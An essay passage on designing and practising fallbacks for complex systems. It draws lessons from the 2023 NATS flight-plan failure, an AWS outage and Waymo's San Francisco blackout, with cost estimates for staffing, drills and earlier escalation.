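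Separately written programs are not fully independent either. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because some problems have hard parts that different people get wrong.

A cheaper option is to avoid sending the backup the input that stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. NATS objected that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was at fault or many, and Frequentis Comsoft warned that losing a message might corrupt later ones. The review panel still favoured setting such plans aside. A limit might be a workable compromise. For example, the system could set aside one plan, alert a person and carry on, but stop if it found three within ten minutes.

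The number of people on duty should depend on how many machines could call for help at once after a single event, rather than on the average number of calls. Where this would take too many people, designers can remove the need to call, as Waymo did with its blackout marker, or reduce service sooner. Requests from Waymo's cars surged almost an hour before the company suspended rides, and every new ride in that hour kept a car on the streets. An early suspension will sometimes prove unnecessary, but cancelling a few rides does much less harm than delaying an ambulance.

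**Practice on live work.** The staff at Swanwick typed in rejected flight plans on ordinary days, so they were in practice when they suddenly had to do it for the whole country. The Prestwick centre had terminals too, but NATS had not trained anyone there to enter a full plan. This is the best evidence in these cases for using a fallback regularly. Regular use also protects against the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

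Live practice also does some harm. Suppose a hospital turns off its medicine-order software for an hour a month, and staff process 400 orders by hand each time. If staff mishandle 2 percent of orders and the software mishandles 1 percent, the practice causes 48 extra mishandled orders a year. Suppose also that staff without practice would mishandle 5 percent in a real outage. Practice then prevents 12 mishandled orders per hour of outage, so it breaks even at four hours of outages a year. At ten hours it prevents 120 and is clearly worthwhile. At two hours it prevents only 24, and the hospital should use a simulator instead.

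Drills also test equipment and the links between organisations. NATS briefed airlines and airports through a telephone conference system that couldn't cope with the demand. The reviewers thought a realistic test would have revealed this, and they recommended regular joint rehearsals. An inquiry into a NATS outage in 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning, so a recommendation alone may not achieve much. San Francisco wants California to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test the plans with the city, on paper and on the road.

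**People need authority to improvise.** Hollnagel's argument for letting people adjust is strongest when a fallback fails, because the written plan no longer covers the situation. AWS's engineers had no procedure for the jammed leases and worked one out in under two hours. They were also free to turn off an automatic safeguard that was doing harm. At Swanwick, staff found individual flights that could safely leave outside the limits.

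The NATS engineers, by contrast, lost hours by following the rules for seeking help. No single person was in charge of the incident, and the engineers lacked clear documents on how the systems connected. A company could let any engineer on shift call the manufacturer if a problem is still undiagnosed after 30 minutes. Authority to improvise still needs limits, and a sensible one is to prefer reversible steps. Holding back work and restarting a few machines at a time, as AWS did, is safer than restarting everything at once.

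Organisations often test whether a backup starts, but they should also test the return to normal, which can take much longer than the original repair, as it did in the AWS event. AWS is now building tests of the recovery process that stalled, a limit on how much capacity health checks can remove, and controls that slow incoming work when a queue grows. It also switched off the faulty address automation worldwide pending a fix. A good test would start with a realistic backlog, because a backlog may stall a system that restarts perfectly without one.

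NATS calculated that having detailed system experts on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. Even if they prevented the whole loss of £75 million to £100 million, they would have to do so once every four to nine years to pay for themselves. In August 2023, having an expert on site would have saved only the hour and a half of travel. Enough extra staff to enter 80 percent of flight plans by hand would cost £10.75 million a year, and NATS thinks they would make too many mistakes. The reviewers accepted that neither measure was justified in full, but suggested having experts on site during the busy summer months.

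Calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, three hours earlier would have cost almost nothing. It might not have saved the full three hours, since Frequentis Comsoft worked quickly partly because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes. But calling earlier and naming one person to manage the incident would each probably have helped more than either of the expensive options.

Companies have a reason to spend too little even on worthwhile remedies, because others bear much of the loss. The NATS failure cost airlines alone about £65 million. In San Francisco, firefighters moved Waymo's cars when they had emergencies to attend to, and the city and the company now agree that this happens too often. Regulators can correct the incentive by making companies demonstrate their fallbacks before they expand. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises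 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could take down the mobile network along with the power, leaving the cars unable to reach a remote agent. A useful test would be to cut that connection for part of a fleet and see where the cars stop.
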